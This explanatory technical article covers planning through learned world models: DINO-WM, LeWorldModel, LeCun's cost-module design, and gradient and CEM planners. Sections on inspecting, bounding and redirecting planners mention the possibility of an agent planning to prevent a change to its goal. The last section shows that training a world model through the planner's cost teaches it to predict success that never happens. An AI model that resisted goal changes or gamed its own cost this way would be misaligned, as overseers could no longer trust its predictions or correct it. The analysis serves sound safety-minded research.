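# Inspecting, bounding and redirecting planning through learned world models

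## What it means to plan through a learned world model

A world model is a function that predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. Before acting, an agent can use the model to test a sequence of actions. It predicts where the sequence would lead, scores the result, and revises the sequence until the score stops improving. Engineers have worked this way for decades with models derived by hand from physics. Newer systems use neural networks that learn the model from recordings, often only camera images and a log of motor commands.

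In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) trace the idea of learning the model to an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a separate module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. They credit a 2018 paper by Schmidhuber and David Ha with bringing the idea into modern deep learning. The term "world model" now also covers video generators that produce the next frame of a scene for people to watch. A planner needs only a prediction that it can compare with a goal, and the planners described below make that comparison in a compressed form, without generating images.

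### From a picture of the goal to a push

Push-T is a common test in robotics research. A pusher, shown as a blue dot, has to shove a T-shaped block into a given position on a flat simulated surface. The agent receives its goal as an image of the finished scene, with both the pusher and the block in place. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that solves most instances of the task and has all the parts that matter for planning through a learned world model.

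The first part is the encoder, a network that turns a camera image into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises the scene. DINO-WM uses DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on a very large collection of images, and leaves it unchanged. DINOv2 divides the image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The same encoder processes the goal image, so the current and goal scenes become two points in the same space.

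The world model itself takes the last few latent states and the actions that went with them, and predicts the next latent state. Zhou and colleagues trained it for Push-T on 18,500 recorded runs, made by replaying expert demonstrations with varying amounts of noise. Training adjusted the model's weights to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the latent state the encoder computed from the real next frame. The training used no reward or success labels. The planner reached the goal in 8 per cent of trials when the model was trained on 200 runs, 48 per cent with 1,000, and 92 per cent with the full set.

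To predict more than one step ahead, the system feeds the world model's output back into it. The model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the first planned action, then predicts the following state from that prediction and the second action, and so on to the end of the plan. This sequence of predicted states is called a rollout. Errors can accumulate because each prediction after the first starts from an earlier prediction rather than a new image.

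The cost is a single number, and lower is better. In DINO-WM, it is the squared distance between the last latent state of the rollout and the latent state of the goal image. The intermediate states are not part of this calculation, so two plans that end in the same predicted state have the same cost, even if they take different routes.

The planner's job is to find the actions with the lowest predicted cost, and there are two main ways to do it. Gradient-based planning works because the encoder's output, the predictions and the cost form one differentiable calculation, so a computer can work out how a small change to each number in the action sequence would affect the predicted cost. The planner starts from a random sequence, adjusts every action slightly in the direction that lowers the predicted cost, and repeats the adjustment for a fixed number of rounds. The world model's weights stay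 fixed throughout.

The cross-entropy method (CEM) uses no derivatives. It samples many action sequences at random, scores each one with a rollout, keeps the best, and samples again around those. For Push-T, *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 sequences per round, and the best 30 determine the centre and spread of the next round's sampling. It runs up to 30 rounds, so one plan can take as many as 9,000 rollouts. CEM is not guaranteed to find the best plan, and it becomes harder to use as the number of action variables grows.

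With DINO-WM, gradient-based planning did much worse than CEM, even though the derivative gives the planner a direction and random sampling does not. When the agent carried out a whole plan without looking again, CEM succeeded on 86 per cent of Push-T trials and gradient-based planning on 28 per cent. In a simple maze, the figures were 80 and 22 per cent. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to training. The network learns to predict one step along recorded behaviour, but the planner uses it to judge action sequences unlike any in the recordings. The paper reports that, with a changed training procedure, gradient-based planning matches or beats CEM in a tenth of the time.

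In model-predictive control (MPC), an agent plans several steps ahead, executes the first few actions, takes a new image and plans again. If a push goes slightly wrong, the next plan starts from the actual result. Adding MPC to CEM raised DINO-WM's success rate from 80 to 98 per cent in the maze and from 74 to 96 per cent in a task with two rooms and a door. On Push-T, the rate rose only from 86 to 90 per cent, a difference of two trials in fifty.

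Methods that share a name can differ in how often the agent replans. Maes and colleagues describe the standard scheme, in which the agent executes only the first part of a plan before replanning, but in their experiments it executed the entire plan, 25 simulator steps, before observing again. On the three tasks for which they state a limit of 50 steps, that allows two plans. The number of steps executed before replanning matters to anyone who hopes to check a plan before the robot moves, because it determines how long the robot will act on the plan after the check.

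### Policies and planners

Most trained agents use a policy, a function that maps a state to an action in one pass through a network, without searching. Zhou and colleagues object that such a network must have learned, by the end of training, how to act in every situation it will meet. A planner instead learns in training to predict how pushes move blocks in general, then searches at run time for the pushes that suit a particular block and goal.

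The distinction between a policy, which looks up an action, and a planner, which searches for one, is not clear-cut. A policy can take a goal as a second input, as do three methods that Maes and colleagues compare with their planner, so accepting a new goal image does not by itself make a system a planner. Nor does having a world model, since agents in the Dreamer family train a policy on the world model's predictions, but the trained policy then chooses actions without the world model. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term "policy route" for world models that output actions or values instead of images, a category that does not follow this distinction.

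A planner is distinctive because, when it chooses an action, it contains a set of candidate actions, a predicted consequence for each, and the cost used to choose among them. A policy network may compute something equivalent in its hidden layers, but its design does not require it to, and nobody knows in advance where to look.

### LeCun's blueprint and the systems built since

The best-known design for a planning agent comes from Yann LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The design has six modules. The perception module estimates the state of the world from sensor signals, and the world model predicts future states. The cost module gives each actual or predicted state a single number. It has a fixed part, the intrinsic cost, and a trained part, the critic, which predicts future intrinsic cost. The actor proposes and improves action sequences, and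 a short-term memory stores the states and their costs. The configurator sets up the other modules for the task, which includes setting the weights of the cost terms. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable so that gradients can be used for planning, reasoning and learning. He also wants training to leave the intrinsic cost unchanged, to protect against "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

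The same agent can act in two ways. In LeCun's Mode-2, it runs the full loop of proposing actions, predicting their outcomes, scoring them and improving the proposal. This is slow and occupies the agent's only world model, so he adds Mode-1, in which a policy picks an action immediately. The policy learns by imitating the planner's results. It is called an amortised policy because the search is done during training, and the agent can then act without repeating it.

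LeCun claims little originality for the parts. He calls the planning procedure essentially MPC, which control engineers have used for decades, except that the agent learns both the world model and the cost. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a preview of the paper, listed how to train the critic and how to build the configurator among the details still to be defined. DINO-WM and its successor LeWorldModel have an encoder, a world model, a planner and a distance to a goal image, but no critic, configurator or intrinsic cost. Their results are therefore evidence about the planning loop, and only indirectly about LeCun's full architecture.

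Few systems use the loop even in this form. LeCun's preferred kind of world model, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts the encoder's summary of the next observation rather than the observation itself. Wang and colleagues catalogued 163 implemented systems up to June 2026 and assigned five to this family. Three systems in this line recur in the debate about planning.

Zhou and colleagues introduced DINO-WM in November 2024. They trained a separate world model for each type of environment on between 1,000 and 20,000 recorded runs, many of which consisted of random actions. The goal is always an image. Unlike earlier planners, DINO-WM uses no rewards. When they trained TD-MPC2, which is designed to learn from rewards, on the same recordings without rewards, it reached no goals on the four tasks measured by success rate. After training on four block shapes, DINO-WM succeeded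 with unseen shapes in only 34 per cent of trials.

Meta released V-JEPA 2-AC in 2025. It is the action-conditioned version of V-JEPA 2, a model trained on video without human labels. Maes and colleagues group it with DINO-WM because both use a pretrained encoder and learn dynamics from recordings without rewards. Zidan and colleagues cite V-JEPA 2 as a sign that large-scale video training can produce simulators fit for robot planning.

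LeWorldModel (LeWM), of March 2026, trains its encoder and world model together instead of using a ready-made encoder. It learns from pixels and actions alone, on 10,000 to 20,000 recorded runs for each task. Training the two together risks collapse, in which the encoder maps every image to the same point and prediction becomes perfect but useless. A second term in the training objective prevents this by pushing the latent states to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution. LeWM has 15 million parameters and a latent state of 192 numbers, compared with about 75,000 numbers in DINO-WM. It trains in a few hours on one graphics processor and finds a plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. The goal is again an image. Across four simulated tasks, LeWM beats DINO-WM on Push-T and on a two-jointed arm, trails it slightly at moving a cube, and does worst in the two-room task,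 the simplest of the four.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs) in Paris to build systems that choose actions by predicting their consequences. According to the Observer, the company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, and the intended uses for its systems include industrial process control, robotics and health care. LeCun does not expect quick results.

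### Inspecting, bounding and redirecting

A planner keeps its predictions, cost function and goal separate, so people have hoped to do things with it that are hard to do with a policy. Three of these hopes need exact statements because each has a weak version that is easy to satisfy.

Inspecting means learning from the agent's internals what it expects and what it intends. Here, "expects" refers to the rollout, and "intends" refers to the action sequence the planner chose and the cost that led the planner to choose it. On Push-T, an inspector would want to know where the model predicts the block will be after each push, and whether the plan scored well because of the block or because some other feature of the image happened to match the goal. Storing the rollout does not answer either question, because its latent states are unlabelled numbers. Of the 163 systems in Wang and colleagues' catalogue,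 only six let a user query the state of objects or physical parameters while the model runs. A reading must also be correct, and a persuasive picture of the predicted future could be wrong about what the planner used.

Bounding means guaranteeing that the agent does not pursue certain outcomes. Adding a penalty to the planner's cost function does not guarantee this, because the planner will still select a forbidden outcome whenever the rest of the score improves by enough. DINO-WM's basic cost function lacks even this penalty, so it gives the same score to a plan that drags the pusher through a forbidden zone and one that goes around it, provided both end in the same place. A rule about which predicted outcomes the planner may choose also cannot prevent accidents that the world model failed to predict. Guaranteeing what will happen in the world therefore requires a further claim about how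 far off the predictions can be.

Redirecting a deployed system means changing its goal and having its behaviour follow. On Push-T, an operator swaps one goal image for another, and the planner searches again using the same world model, without retraining. Redirection fails if the new goal lies where the world model predicts badly, or if an amortised policy trained under the old goal still supplies the actions. Push-T cannot show whether an agent would let anyone change its goal, because the world model there covers only a pusher and a block. That model does not represent the person who swaps the images, so the planner could not form a plan to prevent the swap.

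## How one differentiable cost serves planning, reasoning and learning

DINO-WM's cost is a distance to one goal image, while the cost module in LeCun's 2022 design has many terms. LeCun wants the module's gradient to improve plans, help the agent infer facts it cannot observe, and train parts of the agent. All three uses rely on the chain rule, but he is much more definite about how the gradient improves a plan than about what it should train.

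### The terms of the cost

LeCun writes the cost of a state s as a sum of two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, and TC, the "trainable cost", is the critic. Each part is itself a weighted sum:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

Every term takes a state and returns one number. LeCun's examples of intrinsic terms for a robot penalise excessive force on the body, dangerous heat and low energy reserves. Other terms would make a legged robot stand up, or make an agent seek human company or unfamiliar situations. Meta AI's preview of the paper also counted violating hard-coded behavioural constraints as an intrinsic cost. The configurator sets the weights u and v, so it can change the agent's priorities without retraining any term.

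Suppose a robot's cost function has an intrinsic term for motor heat and a trained term for the distance between a block and its proper place. Plan A puts the block in place but overheats the motor, with a heat cost of 4 and a distance cost of 0. Plan B stops early, with a heat cost of 0 and a distance cost of 3. If both weights are 1, plan B has the lower total cost. If the configurator doubles the weight on distance, plan B's total rises to 6 while plan A's stays at 4, so the robot carries out plan A.

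The intrinsic cost is only partly fixed, because its terms cannot change but their weights can, and a small enough weight makes any term irrelevant. LeCun recommends that the configurator only reweight these terms, because more complex adjustments could make the agent's basic drives, including its safety guardrails, hard to control. He allows much more flexible adjustment of the critic.

An engineer could specify behaviour without a cost, by programming a response to each condition or by training a policy to copy an expert's actions. LeCun prefers an objective because the designer does not have to work out the whole behaviour in advance, and the agent can find another way to meet the objective when conditions change. In his proposal, the agent could also infer an objective from what experts do, which would add a term to the critic.

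### How the critic learns

A planner can count only the costs that fall inside its rollout. If a robot plans ten seconds ahead and its battery will last another minute, driving away from the charger appears to have no cost. The critic predicts the costs that come after the rollout ends. It also saves computation, since one pass through the critic can replace many further steps of the world model.

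The training examples come from the agent's short-term memory. When the intrinsic cost module scores a state, the memory stores the time τ, the state s(τ) and the cost IC(s(τ)). To train the critic, the agent retrieves an old state together with the intrinsic cost it stored some delay δ later. It then adjusts the critic's weights to reduce the squared difference:

(IC(s(τ + δ)) − TC(s(τ)))²

Suppose a robot is far from its charger at second 10, with an intrinsic cost of 0, and has an empty battery at second 60, with an intrinsic cost of 5. With a delay of 50 seconds, the critic is trained to predict 5 from the state at second 10. If it predicts 1, the squared error is 16, and training raises the prediction without anyone having to label the state as dangerous. A plan that ends far from the charger then has a higher cost, even if nothing goes wrong during the rollout.

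A critic that predicts the cost after a fixed delay misses damage that comes earlier or later. LeCun presents this as the simplest case and also mentions critics that predict a discounted total, in which later costs count for less. He compares the method to A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that also trains a critic. As in reinforcement learning, the stored costs depend on what the agent did in the meantime. A robot that always drove back to its charger in time would store pairs that link being far from the charger with a low cost. The memory can also hold states that the world model predicted during planning, and a critic trained on those inherits the model's mistakes.

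LeCun also has the critic represent subgoals chosen by the configurator. The squared difference above does not train it to do this, because learning to predict future battery trouble does not teach a network to judge whether a nut is on a screw. For such conditions, he suggests training a transformer to measure how far a state is from satisfying them, but he does not give a loss function.

Cost terms from different origins are hard to add together because their units may differ. LeCun calls the number that the cost module returns "energy". Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, lecture notes based on LeCun's summer-school lectures of July 2022, point out that energies have arbitrary units, which makes separately trained models hard to combine. A critic that predicts intrinsic cost has the same units as that cost, but a separately trained subgoal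 term does not, so its weight v has to convert the units as well as set the priority.

Later work has tested a cost that accounts for what happens after the rollout ends. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes a way to train the latent space so that the distance between two states approximates the cost of getting from one to the other. With an ordinary distance, gradient-based planning can stop at a local minimum, a plan that no small change improves although a better plan exists. The new distance is meant to reduce the number of local minima, and it consistently improved planning over standard JEPA models on the paper's control tasks. This supports learning a long-range cost, but the paper's cost measures how hard it is to reach a goal, while LeCun's critic is supposed to predict future battery trouble or overheating.

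### The gradient of a plan

Write f for the world model. Starting from the current state s₀, the rollout is s₁ = f(s₀, a₀), s₂ = f(s₁, a₁), and so on to the last state sₙ. LeCun generally takes the cost of the plan to be the sum over the predicted states:

F = C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(sₙ)

A change to the action aₜ changes the next state, sₜ₊₁, and through it every state after that. The chain rule multiplies the effects along this path and adds up what they do to the cost. It is easiest to work backwards from the end. Let gₜ stand for the change in total cost per unit of change in the state sₜ. Then:

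gₙ = ∂C/∂sₙ

gₜ = ∂C/∂sₜ + gₜ₊₁ × ∂sₜ₊₁/∂sₜ

∂F/∂aₜ = gₜ₊₁ × ∂sₜ₊₁/∂aₜ

A small change in the last state affects only that state's own cost, while a small change in an earlier state affects that state's cost and, through the world model, everything that follows. The third line converts the effect of a state into the effect of the action that led to it. One forward pass through the rollout and one backward pass give the derivative for every action in the plan. When states are long vectors, the terms ∂sₜ₊₁/∂sₜ are matrices, but the procedure is the same.

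Planners that aim for a goal image usually keep only the last cost. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) writes their objective as one nested function whose only free variables are the actions.

A block on a line makes a small enough example to work by hand. The world model is s′ = s + 0.5a, so a push of strength 1 moves the block by 0.5. The block starts at 0, the goal is 1, the plan has two actions, and the cost is (s₂ − 1)². The derivative of the next state with respect to the current state is 1, and with respect to the action it is 0.5. Working backwards:

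g₂ = 2(s₂ − 1)

g₁ = g₂ × 1 = 2(s₂ − 1)

∂F/∂a₁ = g₂ × 0.5 = s₂ − 1

∂F/∂a₀ = g₁ × 0.5 = s₂ − 1

Both actions have the same derivative because each push moves the final position by the same amount. In each round, the planner multiplies the derivative by a step size of 0.5 and subtracts the result from each action.

| Round | Actions (a₀, a₁) | Predicted positions (s₁, s₂) | Cost | Derivative for each action |
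|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 2 | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.375, 0.75) | 0.0625 | −0.25 |

Each round halves the remaining distance, so the cost falls to a quarter of its previous value and the actions approach (1, 1). The real block does not move during these rounds.

Any two pushes that add up to 2 would also reach the goal, including (2, 0). The planner arrives at (1, 1) because it started from (0, 0). If it had started from (1, 0), it would have approached (1.5, 0.5). Anyone reading the plan should know that the split between the two pushes comes from the starting guess, not the cost.

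LeCun's sum over all states removes this freedom. If the cost also includes (s₁ − 1)², the derivatives at the start become −2 for the first push and −1 for the second, because the first push now affects both terms of the cost. The lowest-cost plan is (2, 0), which moves the block to the goal with the first push and keeps it there.

Gradient-based planning has no direction to follow where the derivative of the cost is zero. On Push-T, if the pusher's planned path misses the block entirely, a slightly different path will usually miss it too, so a cost that depends only on the block does not change. Where the cost jumps or the choices are discrete, LeCun suggests tree search, dynamic programming and other gradient-free methods. A planner also need not use the derivative of a differentiable cost. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026),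 the basic cost averages squared differences over 256 image patches with 1,280 numbers each. This formula is easy to differentiate, but the planner searches with CEM and uses only the cost's value.

### Why the world cannot pass a gradient back

The planner in the example could calculate its derivatives because it had the formula s′ = s + 0.5a. A neural network is a much longer formula, but each step in it also has a known derivative. A real block may respond quite smoothly to a push, but the camera records only where the block went, not where it would have gone after a slightly harder push. LeCun describes this by saying that the world is not differentiable, meaning that the chain rule can run from the cost back through the perception network but no further.

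Without a model, an agent has to estimate the derivative by trying actions. In the example, it could push with a strength of 0.1 and then not push at all. The block would end at 0.05 and the cost would be 0.9025 instead of 1, a drop of 0.0975. Dividing the change in cost by 0.1 gives a slope of −0.975, close to the true value of −1. The agent would then return the block to 0 and test the second push. Improving a plan of 50 numbers once this way takes 51 real trials, including one with the plan unaltered. Policy-gradient methods in reinforcement learning vary many actions at random instead of one at a time, but they also learn from repeated trials. LeCun considers this slow and potentially dangerous. In his example, a self-driving car might need thousands of trials to learn that taking a bend too fast ends badly.

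Dawid and LeCun draw a second contrast with reinforcement learning, where the reward normally comes from the environment and the agent can find out its value only by acting. In LeCun's design, the cost function is part of the agent, which can apply it to states that have not occurred. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds because, as LeCun notes, actor-critic reinforcement learning trains a critic that gives a differentiable approximation of the reward.

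The planner always follows the derivative of the predicted cost. If the real block moved only 0.25 for a push of strength 1, the plan (1, 1) would still have a predicted cost of zero but would leave the block halfway.

### Varying actions, unknown facts or weights

In planning, the actions vary and everything else stays fixed. The same calculation contains other numbers that gradient descent could change.

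Reasoning, as LeCun uses the word, means finding values that satisfy a set of constraints, or that violate them as little as possible. The energy measures the violation. Some of the values describe facts that the agent cannot observe, and he calls these latent variables. (They are separate from the latent state, which the encoder computes directly from an image.) In one of his examples, the agent has a picture of a car approaching a fork in the road and another picture of the same car a few seconds later. The latent variable z records whether the car turned left or right. The agent tries both values and keeps the one under which the two pictures fit together best:

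F(x, y) = minimum over z of E(x, y, z)

Here x is the first picture, y is the second, and E is the energy. The agent can try both values of z if there are only two, but if z can take any value in a range, it can follow the gradient of E.

Suppose the agent with the block does not know how slippery the table is. Its model is s′ = s + za, where z stands for the slipperiness. It has pushed the block once from 0 with a strength of 1 and seen it stop at 0.5. The energy is the squared difference between the observed and predicted positions, (0.5 − z)². Starting from z = 0, the derivative is −1, and a step size of 0.25 takes z to 0.25. The next step takes it to 0.375, and further steps bring it closer to 0.5. The agent thus infers the table's slipperiness from a push it has already made.

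Learning can use exactly the same arithmetic. Replace z with a weight w in the world model, and the same recorded push moves w from 0 to 0.25 and on towards 0.5. The difference lies in what happens to the result. The agent works out z afresh for each table, whereas w stays in the network and affects every later prediction, so training has to fit it to many recorded pushes at once. Dawid and LeCun have an example in which both kinds of number appear side by side. A model has learned the shape of an ellipse, and its energy for a point (y₁, y₂) is:

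E = (y₁ − r₁ sin z)² + (y₂ − r₂ cos z)²

Training sets the radii r₁ and r₂ once. For each new data point, inference searches for the angle z of the nearest point on the ellipse. The remaining energy is the squared distance between the two points.

LeCun sees no conceptual difference between an action and a latent variable, since the agent has to explore the possible values of both. In practice, though, an agent can choose its actions but not how slippery the table is. If the planner lowered the cost by adjusting the latent variable z along with the pushes, it could produce a plan that works only if the table is as slippery as ice. The value of z has to fit the observations or come from a distribution of plausible values, and the planner should adjust only the actions to lower the cost.

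LeCun's planner treats unknown facts separately from the actions it chooses. It draws several sets of values for the unknown facts, predicts a future for each, and looks for the actions with the lowest average cost. It can also penalise plans whose cost varies a lot between futures. If the unknown fact is an opponent's next move, the planner should instead consider the value that makes the cost highest. The number of possible futures grows quickly with the length of the plan. With two possible values at each step, a ten-step plan has 1,024 possible futures, so the planner has to search selectively.

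Planning, reasoning and learning can therefore share a method, and even a network, without sharing an objective. In the examples above, planning reduced the distance from the predicted position to the goal, while reasoning and learning reduced the error in explaining a past push. A planner's goal can conflict with a model's accuracy, as it would if training changed w to bring the predicted block closer to the goal.

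In *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, the slides of an April 2022 talk, LeCun (2022) says that the energy is "used for inference, not for learning", and Dawid and LeCun repeat the point. Yet in his June paper, LeCun lists learning among the uses of the energy's gradient. The two claims can be reconciled because learning uses this gradient as part of a larger objective. In an energy-based model, the energy measures how well two things fit together, and training has to lower it for pairs that belong together and keep it higher for the rest. Lowering it only for the observed pairs may lead to collapse, so training minimises a separate loss function built from the energy. The loss for a JEPA includes the prediction error, which is its energy, plus terms that keep the latent states informative.

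LeCun acknowledges that how much of human reasoning fits this scheme is an open question. Dawid and LeCun note that logical reasoning is hard to combine with deep learning because gradients require quantities that can change by small amounts. LeCun hopes that training will produce representations in which discrete choices become continuous, so that the planner can move gradually from one option towards another.

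### From slow planning to fast reaction

In Mode-2, the agent runs the full planning loop until the predicted cost stops falling, then acts. It stores the states and costs in short-term memory, so each planning episode also produces training data for the critic.

Mode-1 skips the search and uses a policy, A:

a₀ = A(s₀)

Neither the world model nor the cost affects this choice, but both can still learn from it. The cost module scores the state and stores the result for the critic, and the world model can predict the next state and correct itself when the next observation arrives. LeCun also notes that an agent can run several policies at once but can plan only one complicated task at a time.

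The policy learns to imitate the planner through training that reduces the difference between their actions in each recorded state. With the block on a line and two pushes per plan, a planner that always starts its search from (0, 0) chooses a first push of 1 from position 0, a push of 0.5 from position 0.5, and no push from position 1. The policy A(s) = 1 − s reproduces all three first pushes with one subtraction each, instead of the several rounds of prediction and scoring that the planner needed.

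The policy contains no predicted positions and no cost. The goal, position 1, is now built into its formula. This training doesn't use the cost gradient directly, because the planner has already used it to find the actions and the policy only copies them. LeCun gives no test for when the policy is good enough to act without the planner, but he suggests a cautious use for it: the policy can supply a starting guess, which the planner then improves as usual.

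### What the 2022 paper leaves open

Version 0.9.2, which LeCun posted on OpenReview in June 2022, gives the form of the cost, the planning loop, a simple loss for the critic and a way to train the policy. It also gives four criteria for training the world model. The latent states of the earlier and later observations should each carry as much information as possible about their observations, the later state should be easy to predict from the earlier one, and the latent variable should contribute as little as possible to the prediction.

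LeCun leaves much of the machinery around these parts unspecified. He does not prescribe how the actor should search, and he warns that the optimisation may be very difficult in practice even though every module is differentiable. He describes no mechanism for going through the possible values of the unknown facts. He calls the design of the short-term memory "fuzzy". He considers the configurator the most mysterious part, because it has to break a complex task into subgoals and nobody has specified how it would learn to do that.

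He does describe what a subgoal would look like once the agent has one. In his hierarchical version, a high-level world model makes coarse predictions over longer periods, and its "actions" are conditions the lower level must bring about. To catch a train, for instance, the agent must get to the station. Each condition becomes a cost, and the lower-level planner searches for actions that reduce it. The same planning method can work at several levels if the high-level model has learned a useful set of conditions.

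The paper is least clear about which parts the cost should train. LeCun writes that the gradient of the energy can travel back through the world model, the actor and the perception module "for planning, reasoning, and learning". Planning requires this path because the gradient has to pass through the world model to reach the actions, but this can happen without changing the model's weights. To train the world model, he describes self-supervised prediction, in which the model's error is measured against the next observation. Comparing his design with reinforcement learning, he argues that most of the system's parameters should learn from large numbers of observations, and that reward plays a relatively minor role.

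Dawid and LeCun write that the world model "may be primarily trained" by self-supervision, which leaves room for some other signal. LeCun himself proposes making the latent states more useful for a class of tasks by adding outputs that predict quantities known to matter for those tasks. This would train the model on another prediction error, not on the cost of a plan. He never says that one cost should train perception, world model, critic and policy together end to end. The differentiable design would permit this, but doing so is a further choice that would affect how accurately the world model predicts.

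Systems built since then have made this choice in different ways. *VJEPA* (2026) describes LeCun's proposal as conceptual and credits later work with the first concrete planners of this kind that take actions into account. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, the encoder and the world model stay fixed throughout the experiments, so the goal cannot alter the predictions. *Traj-LeWM* (2026) describes a system that uses a learned cost both to help train the encoder and, at run time, to rank candidate plans alongside the usual distance to the goal. The system learns to score complete predicted trajectories by comparing good examples with bad ones, which include trajectories paired with the wrong goal, trajectories altered along the way that still end in the right place, and failures from actual runs. Both uses of the cost are among those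 LeCun had in mind, although engineers would design his intrinsic cost and it would stay fixed rather than being learned.

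## What happens to the world model when it is trained through the planner

The chain rule gives the gradient of a predicted cost with respect to each planned action, and it can also give the gradient with respect to the weights of the world model and the encoder. Some designers use this second gradient to train those weights, hoping for a model that serves the planner better. This training may make the model less legible, meaning that it is harder for a person to tell from the model's latent states what it predicts will happen.

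### Learning to expect success

Take the block on a line again, but let training adjust how far the model expects a push to move it. The world model is s′ = s + θa, and θ starts at its true value of 0.5. The block starts at 0, the goal is 1, and both planned pushes stay fixed at 0.5. The predicted final position is θ × (0.5 + 0.5) = θ, so the predicted cost and its derivative are:

C(θ) = (θ − 1)²

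dC/dθ = 2(θ − 1) = −1 at θ = 0.5

One gradient step of size 0.5 raises θ to 1. The model now predicts that the block will reach the goal, at a cost of zero. The real block still stops at 0.5, where the true cost is 0.25, so the plan is no better than before. A planner that starts from these two pushes will now keep them, because their predicted cost cannot go any lower.

Adding a prediction error to the loss limits the damage but does not remove it. Suppose training minimises (θ − 0.5)² + λ(θ − 1)², where the first term is the error in predicting where the block stopped and λ is the weight on the planning cost. The minimum is at θ = (0.5 + λ)/(1 + λ), which is 0.75 when λ = 1 and about 0.545 when λ = 0.1. Recording more pushes would not help, because the prediction error is averaged over them and its weight relative to the planning cost would stay the same.

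Training can also produce the same false success by changing the encoder. If the cost is the distance between the predicted final state and the encoded goal image, training can lower it by encoding different scenes alike. This is the same collapse that LeWorldModel's second loss term prevents, but here the planning cost would cause it.

The usual protection is to train the model against targets it cannot alter, such as an observed image, an observed reward or an expert's action. These targets differ in how much of the world the model must get right to match them.

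### How far the gradient reaches

In DINO-WM, the cost gradient stops at the actions. Its world model learns from this loss:

L = ‖p(enc(oₜ₋ₕ … oₜ), α(aₜ₋ₕ … aₜ)) − enc(oₜ₊₁)‖²

The o terms are camera images, enc is the encoder, p is the predictor, and α is a small network that prepares the actions for the predictor. Training updates only p and α and does not use the planner's cost. Zhou and colleagues also trained a decoder, which turns latent states back into images for people to view, and they normally trained it separately. When they let the decoder's error train the predictor as well, success on Push-T fell from 92 to 80 per cent. An added training objective can therefore hurt planning even when it concerns only the camera images.

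Dreamer lets the gradient pass through the world model without changing it. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, trained the model to maximise the expected sum, over time, of:

ln q(oₜ | sₜ) + ln q(rₜ | sₜ) − β KL(p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) ‖ q(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁))

The first term favours latent states from which a decoder can reconstruct the image, and the second favours states that reveal the reward r. The KL term measures how far the next state predicted without the new image differs from the state inferred with it. This objective updates the encoder, the transition model, the image decoder and the reward predictor. A separate objective trains the policy, whose weights are φ:

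maximise over φ: E[V(sₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) + … + V(sₜ₊ₕ)]

V combines predicted rewards with a critic's estimate of later rewards. The gradient of V flows back through the imagined states and actions to the policy parameters φ. This step keeps the world model's weights fixed, so it cannot raise V by changing the model to predict higher rewards.

Dreamer averaged 823 points on 20 visual control tasks after five million steps. PlaNet, an earlier system that searched for actions at run time, averaged 332. The task still affects Dreamer's model indirectly, through the reward term and the data, which depend on where the policy takes the agent. Zhou and colleagues object that a model trained this way is accurate only in the region its policy covers. According to *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026), DreamerV3 has since replaced the first version and handles more than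 150 tasks with one configuration.

MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, trains the model itself on reward and value. It learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without a simulator to plan with. Its planner is Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible action sequences and explores further where the predicted value is high or where a policy network favours the move. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, write the loss for a run of K predicted steps as:

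L = Σₖ lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pₜ₊ₖ) + Σₖ lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vₜ₊ₖ) + Σₖ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rₜ₊ₖ) + c‖θ‖²

Here p, v and r are the policy, value and reward that the networks predict after k steps inside the model. Their targets are π, the tree search's distribution over moves; z, the outcome of the game or a sum of later rewards; and u, the reward actually received. The last term discourages large weights. Minimizing this loss trains the encoder, the world model and the policy and value networks together, and none of its terms compares a latent state with an observation.

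MuZero's tree search supplies training targets, and the gradient runs through the model's own unrolled steps, not back through the search. Since the reward targets come from real play, the model cannot lower its loss as the block model did, by predicting rewards that never arrive. TD-MPC2, a later system for continuous control, also learns a latent model without a decoder. Zhou and colleagues point out that using reward prediction to shape the latent states makes the model task-specific.

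The gradient reaches furthest when the planner is itself a differentiable part of the network. Value Iteration Networks, Universal Planning Networks and differentiable MPC are early examples. *Traj-LeWM* describes Universal Planning Networks, from 2018, as learning a representation and a differentiable latent-space planner jointly. Pham and Bera write that differentiable MPC opens structured controllers to end-to-end gradients through implicit differentiation, a way of finding how a finished solution depends on the weights. If the training data contain an expert's actions, a loss for such a planner can be:

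L(θ) = ‖a*(θ) − a_expert‖²

The plan a*(θ) is what the planner returns when it uses a model with weights θ. Training through the planner can change every weight that affects the plan, including those of the encoder and the world model.

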